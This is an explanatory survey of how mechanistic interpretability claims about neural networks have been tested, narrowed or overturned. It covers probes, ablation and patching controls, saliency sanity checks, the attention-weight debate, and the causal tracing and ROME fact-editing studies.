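# Rival hypotheses and overturned claims in mechanistic interpretability

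## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Engineers choose how a network trains, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such attempts back to the 1980s. The modern programme took shape with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which described individual neurons and their connections in an image classifier, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which took a similar approach to small language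 models.

Researchers have since revised or rejected several of the field's best-known explanations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace". Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate number in a network, but the full arithmetic is far too long to follow, so they replace it with a short description such as "this part stores the subject of the sentence". Errors enter at this step because many short descriptions can fit the same measurements.

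### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputed explanations concern transformers, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each token enters as a list of numbers. A fixed sequence of processing steps, called layers, then modifies these lists. GPT-2 small, the subject of many interpretability studies, has twelve layers.

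An activation is any number the network computes internally while processing one input. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original input plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

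A layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. Which positions a head draws on is separate from what it copies from them, so an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result.

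After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The stream is a sum, so researchers can split a logit into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLPs (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Many experiments track the difference between two logits, for instance to measure how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John".

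### Features, circuits and the content of a claim

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Individual neurons cannot always serve as the unit of analysis, because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier that Olah's team studied responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is still no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, though most of the field's claims depend on the concept.

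A circuit, in the original sense, is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In work on language models, it more often means a subset of the heads and MLPs, with their connections, that carries out one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers who present a circuit typically don't claim it is the smallest subset that can carry out the behaviour.

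What, then, does a mechanistic explanation assert? Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take the word "mechanism" from the literature on causation, where it means a chain of causes leading from an input to an effect. On that reading a complete claim names a quantity, the place in the network that carries it, the steps by which later parts use it, and the behaviour that results. Each of these can be wrong while the others are right. The usual measure of whether a place matters is its indirect effect,

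IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measurement of the output on input x, z₁ is the activation that normally occurs at the place in question, and z₂ is a value that the experimenter forces on it. Nearly everything contentious in later disputes turns on the choice of z₂.

### A network that adds three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab introduced this way of testing explanations with a toy example similar to this one. Suppose a network takes in three numbers, a, b and c, and always returns their sum. One hypothesis is that an internal site holds a+b and the network adds c later. A rival hypothesis, meaning a different mechanism that fits the same evidence, is that the site holds b+c and the network adds a later.

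Whether the site holds a+b or b+c, the network gives the same output on every ordinary input, because (a+b)+c always equals a+(b+c). On (1,2,3), for example, both accounts give 6. The test is to run the network on (4,5,7), record the activation at the site, and write it into the same site during a run on (1,2,3). If the site holds a+b, it now carries 9, the later layers add the 3 from (1,2,3), and the output is 12. If it holds b+c, it carries 12, the later layers add the 1, and the output is 13.

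The two hypotheses predict different outputs only when a and c change by different amounts between the runs. If the experimenter had taken the activation from (4,5,6), both would have predicted 12, the first as 9+3 and the second as 11+1. Someone who had never written down the rival would have had no reason to check whether the predictions differed, and would have counted 12 as a confirmation.

Even a well-chosen swap does not rule out every rival explanation. The site might store a and b as two separate numbers that are added later. Copying the whole site would then carry both numbers across and again produce 12. To distinguish this explanation from the original one, the experimenter would have to change only part of the site's contents.

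### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which long dominated the study of language models. If the probe predicts well on new data, the property can be recovered from the activations. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know, for instance when the worry is whether a speech model retains the speaker's identity.

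A probe's success does not show that the activations encode the property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. The probe may only be detecting which word it is, because most words belong mainly to one category. In the adding network, a probe for a+b would score well at a site that holds b+c if a and c rose and fell together in the data.

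Recovering information from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this on an image transformer that counts shapes. The transformer cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its answer from one extra token. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations for ones from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but copying a single shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

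*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that classifies statements as true or false. The study broke the probe down into features and removed them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe result alone justifies little more than running an intervention at the spot that was probed.

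### Ablation and its three replacement values

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measures how the model's output changes. A replacement is needed because later layers still need some value to compute with. Zero ablation inserts zero. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset. Resampling ablation inserts the component's activation on a different, randomly chosen input.

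These three replacements can produce different errors even when they destroy exactly the same information. For example, suppose the site in the adding network holds the number a+b directly, and the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. The average squared error in the output is 16.5 under mean ablation, 33 under resampling and 97.5 under zero ablation. Zero ablation gives the largest error because 0 is a meaningful value of a+b that is usually far from the correct one.

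Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that these figures combine. Deletion is the loss of the original information. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make later layers respond as if to some other input or put them in a state that never arose in training. To estimate deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replaced each component's output with the constant that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, this did 33% as much damage for the median component as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the replacement values.

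There are still arguments for resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice because every inserted activation occurs naturally, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means push a model too far from activations it could produce. Both points hold for the component considered alone, but a natural activation can still contradict what the rest of the network has computed about the current input. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson measured. Zero ablation has fewer defenders, and even *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses it for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and repeats those experiments with means.

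Mean and resampling ablation delete only information that varies across the dataset, a limitation that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every test input to the adding network satisfied a+b = 9, ablating the site would change nothing, however heavily the network relied on it. Researchers often want this, because it lets them study one task while leaving general grammar processing intact. But it means that claims based on these ablations must specify the dataset. The same is true of claims about a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Miller et al. found that faithfulness scores also change sharply with seemingly insignificant details of the ablation.

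Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Some networks contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head is ablated and then produce much of the missing output. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

### Activation patching

The swap in the adding network was an instance of activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Resampling ablation is the same operation, and some authors use the terms interchangeably, but the two differ in how the source input is chosen. In patching, the experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one respect, to trace the effect of that difference alone. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark,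 while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt shows which parts track the language. Patching does not detect parts that treat both prompts alike, even if they are necessary.

The direction of activation patching also affects what an experiment tests. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them the other way tests whether the component is necessary for it. If an output depends on both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works. A null result in only one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

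Patching is the strongest of the three methods, but a positive result covers only the kinds of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a patch may carry several correlated variables at once, create an internal state that no real input would produce, or miss a second circuit that does the same job. It recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to fresh examples. A wrong explanation can pass any one of these tests by luck, but is less likely to pass all four.

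### Five kinds of correction and three outcomes

Corrections to published explanations fall into five kinds. Four of them match the four parts of a claim, and the fifth concerns the measurement.

| Kind of correction | What the original claim got wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | The place matters, but it carries a different quantity | A network trained on the board game Othello encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", where the first account had black and white |
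| Wrong algorithm | The network reaches its answer by a different procedure | Researchers have published three different procedures for small networks that multiply permutations |
| Wrong place | The quantity sits elsewhere, or is spread more widely | The layers that patching picked out as the store of a fact were often not the best layers for editing it |
| Wrong behaviour explained | The mechanism is real but accounts for something else, or for less | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, received credit for much of a model's ability to learn from examples |
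| Artefact of the method | The finding would appear even without the mechanism | Some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a classification, barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights |

A better-chosen patch can expose a wrong variable, but detecting the last kind of error, an artefact, requires a null baseline. This is the score the method gives where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, such as on an untrained network.

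An error of any kind can refute a claim or narrow it. A claim is refuted when it is false as stated, as "the site holds a+b" would be if the patched network returned 13. It is narrowed when it stays true over a smaller range. For example, the site might hold a+b only for numbers below ten, while the network handles larger numbers by another route. One of the field's general assumptions, that networks represent concepts as directions, has already been narrowed. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, that all concepts are represented this way, is false for some models, while the weaker version, that some are, has considerable support.

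A claim is absorbed when the observations behind it remain correct but a broader account explains them. If the adding network turned out to keep a running total over lists of any length, the site would still hold a+b, as the second step of a more general procedure. The labels apply to a claim as it was originally stated, so its wording can determine which outcome applies. For example, a failure on numbers above ten refutes "the site always holds a+b" but only narrows "the site holds a+b on the inputs tested".

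## Controls for saliency maps, attention and probes, 2018–2021

Before circuits became a common unit of explanation, researchers explained neural networks with heatmaps over images, attention weights over words, and probes. Between 2018 and 2021, critics showed that each could give convincing results even when the explanation was wrong or had serious alternatives. Several of the controls they built are still in use.

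### Saliency maps of untrained networks

The simplest saliency maps rate each pixel by the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for a class would change if the pixel changed slightly. The Guided Backpropagation variant discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Researchers often chose between such methods by looking at the maps.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced visual judgement with two randomisation tests. The first test overwrites a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each stage. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

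Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, giving nearly the same map even after the researchers had randomised every layer. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the class might now count against it. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs, but fell to about zero when they included them.

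A saliency map can resemble the image even when the network has learned nothing, partly because multiplying a gradient by the input puts the image itself into the map. Convolution also contributes. For a network with one random filter, Adebayo's team worked out that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are switched on. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

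Passing these tests doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Failing them is also weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. When an image has only one object, a correct map and an edge map can highlight much the same pixels, so the test's result depends on the data. The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, and researchers have since made similar comparisons with untrained networks for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a learned dictionary.

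### The dispute over attention weights

The attention dispute mostly concerned recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and produce an internal state for each word. An attention layer gives each state a weight, with the weights summing to one, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the states. Highlighting the heavily weighted words could therefore seem to explain the prediction.

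Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. For one negative review, the network's attention focused on the word "waste". Keeping the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace found weights that focused on "was" instead and gave the same score, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. A likely explanation is that each state in a recurrent network already contains information about the surrounding words, so the information the classifier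 uses is available at many positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text and imposed them on the network, whether or not any trained network would compute them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so one would expect many weightings to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a real alternative must be a whole trained network that makes the same predictions with different attention weights.

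Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained rival networks, rewarding them for matching the original's predictions while diverging from its attention. On film reviews, one rival scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Rivals exist even under the stricter rule, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention is considerably harder to manipulate than the earlier search had suggested.

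"Attention is not not Explanation" also added two baselines. The first fixed all the attention weights to be equal, which lowered F1 by less than one point on two news datasets, so learned attention weights could explain almost nothing about the model's performance there. The second retrained the model from different random starting weights to measure how much attention varies between runs. In one class of a medical dataset, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights looked less remarkable.

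For their main evidence in favour of attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews this model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a trained rival's weights. The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter, but, as with a probe, this does not show that the original network's predictions depended on them. Jain and Wallace had intervened on the network itself, which is the right kind of test for that question, although the states they created were artificial.

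The evidence supports a narrower claim than either title suggests, which is that attention weights in some recurrent classifiers are informative but do not identify a unique reason for a prediction. In 2019 experiments summarised in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words and measured how soon the decision flipped. Multiplying attention by its gradient ranked the words better than using attention alone.

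### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a classifier, and one with enough capacity might learn the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a corpus that labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

To build the control task, they drew a random label for every distinct word in the vocabulary and applied it to each occurrence. "Run" might become a preposition everywhere, whatever the sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and tested it on new sentences. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

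selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, which uses meaningless labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its real accuracy was marginally higher, but it did nearly as well on the meaningless labels. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6, with real accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

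Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network given ELMo's basic word representations. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer was slightly more accurate than the second because probes could recognise individual words more easily there.

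A control task rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. Barez and colleagues go too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself, because the probe may still be reading something correlated with it. The right control also depends on the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore used a control that shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

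*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since the model being probed may help. Its method uses a trained prompt to get answers from the language model, with no separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure, based on how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations. This measure accounts for the effort of extracting a property as well as the final accuracy, and it avoids the need to tune probes for selectivity.

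### Why a network may not use what a probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

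Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. In a network trained on the full data, replacing these with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The word representations didn't account for all of the information, so the researchers trained networks on strings of letters where only the first letter mattered, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it, which suggests that networks keep useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

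Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a model uses a property, by erasing the property and measuring how much worse the model performed. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what remained. Removing any directions might hurt performance, so they also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

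| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing information about parts of speech had a large effect, but removing information about where phrases start did not, even though a probe could identify phrase starts 85% of the time. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

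The control matters most in the top row, where erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT relies on these relations. The finding about phrases is also limited, because BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. When the word was hidden, as in training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

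### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have misinterpreted the neuron.

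The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. Neurons were therefore no more likely than random directions to show a pattern, which a comparison with random sentences alone would have missed.

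Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences sit close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so that topic changes from one dataset to another. Some directions did have a consistent meaning within a single dataset, where the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in 23% to 30% of the cases tested. It did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering data in only 7.4% of cases. Many interpretations of single neurons may therefore hold for one dataset but not for the model in general.

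### The call for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed such failures on an over-reliance on intuition, made worse by attractive pictures. They noted that showing people saliency maps had not helped them predict a model's answers to questions about images. They were equally critical of explanations based on single neurons. One well-known neuron appeared to track the sentiment of a text, but ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. They had also trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class, and found such neurons largely unnecessary.

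They proposed stating hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. As an example, they took the claim that neurons tuned to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test, and improved it in stages. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but shows little. Predicting that ablating them will reduce accuracy is better. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons that detect curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how strongly each neuron responds to curves. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is correct, removing the curve direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

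Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply this standard to more recent work. They judge that causal and mechanistic studies do better than heatmaps because their hypotheses are "weakly to moderately falsifiable". But they object that interventions on a feature often affect several behaviours, work inconsistently across similar inputs, and fail to single out one cause. In their example, a translation model is trained on text where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that produces masculine words could represent either property, and only inputs that have one property without the other can show which.

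They also grade four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None passes on all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two, probes pass on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two, and attention fails on all three. These grades are a position paper's judgements rather than measurements, and the grade for attention is too harsh on the method, because Jain and Wallace turned the informal reading of heatmaps into falsifiable predictions, several of which proved false.

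## Where language models store facts, 2022–2024

GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", so something in its weights must link the building to the city. Researchers looked for such links by intervening on the network, as critics of heatmaps and probes had urged. They could also test whether they had found where a fact was stored by trying to change it there, but this test turned out to be much weaker than it seemed.

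### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for stored facts with a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. The experimenter first runs the model on the original prompt and saves every activation. In a second, corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. In a third run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the answer's probability compared with the corrupted run.

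Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and token recovered as much as 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Some of the strongest effects came, unsurprisingly, from the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. The new finding was a cluster of strong effects in the middle layers, around layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs and the attention outputs separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

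They also froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state before restoring the residual stream. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so those layers must affect the answer through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention did not cause the same loss.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact equally well.

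### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested the mechanism by trying to overwrite facts. They treated an MLP's output weight matrix as a memory in which a pattern of neuron activations (the key) retrieves an output (the value). Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value that one key retrieves.

The key is the average pattern of activations at the subject's last token, taken over short random texts that end with the subject's name. The value comes from an optimisation, which searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, say "Paris", while leaving its completions of "Space Needle is a" much as they were. ROME then computes new weights directly:

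W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The added term is small for any other subject whose key overlaps little with C⁻¹k, so most other memories remain largely intact. The name comes from the added matrix, a single column multiplied by a single row.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test whether such edits do more than make the model repeat a sentence. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

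| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field both before and after the edit.

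ROME worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits generalized to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the layer where causal tracing had found the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. But both results were averages over many facts, so they do not show whether a fact that traces to layer 5 is easier to edit at layer 5.

### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

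Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at every layer, then ran ROME separately at nine layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

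rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, edits should succeed more at layers where the fact's tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, a measure of edit success, was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

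These figures are limited because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The paraphrase results are more persuasive because the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation. That left much for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect added just 2.4 percentage points.

Meng's hypothesis concerned the subject's last token, but Hase and colleagues had by default used the largest tracing effect at any token. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the effect at the subject's last token, and found no positive correlation at any layer. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset of questions and answers called ZSRE, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing again added only 0.2 points among the 74 facts whose tracing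 effects were concentrated in a few layers, which is evidence against the explanation that most facts are so spread out that every edit hits part of them.

Tracing was also less precise than a map of single layers suggests, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers together. Meng's team had restored ten. In GPT-J, a ten-layer window makes the peaks cluster at layer 5, because that is the lowest layer with a full window around it. With narrower windows, those peaks move towards layer 1. When Hase and colleagues restored five layers, many facts peaked outside the range that editing methods had targeted (layers 4 to 9), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

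Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the answer it gave under noise. None of these edits made the tracing and editing results match. The closest match came from an artificial task that copies the conditions of causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model produce the true answer even though the subject is noisy. Tracing added 3.2 points on this task when five layers were fine-tuned, the most in any of their comparisons of rewrite scores.

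This refutes the claim that causal tracing shows which layer to edit to change a particular fact. It doesn't refute the tracing measurements or the finding that MLPs at the subject's last token contribute to recall, both of which Hase and colleagues accept. They also note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They conclude that tracing shows where information about the answer appears during a run, which is a different question from where editing the weights can redirect the output.

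Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed in layers where tracing finds nothing because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This is close to Meng's conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 18 is not evidence that the original fact was stored there, because the edit would have worked in other layers too. Neither team was sure how interchangeable layers are. Both cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues, Meng's team for the claim that layers can be swapped with little harm and Hase's for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

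Researchers kept using tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited that MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a language model with a different architecture, used the safer method of measuring how well edits worked at each layer.

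### Knowledge neurons

A year before causal tracing, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) made the more specific claim that about four MLP neurons, on average, express each fact in BERT, and that most of these neurons are in the top layers.

To find the neurons for a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", they hid the answer and scored each neuron by its effect on the probability of "Dublin". The score adds up the gradient of that probability as the neuron rises from zero to its actual value, w̄:

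score = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα.

They scored neurons on several phrasings of the same fact and kept those that scored highly on most of them, to exclude neurons that respond to the wording. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activity had almost no effect. The zeroing result is weaker than it seems, because the integral above equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues had in effect selected the neurons for the same effect they then tested. Doubling them is a more independent test.

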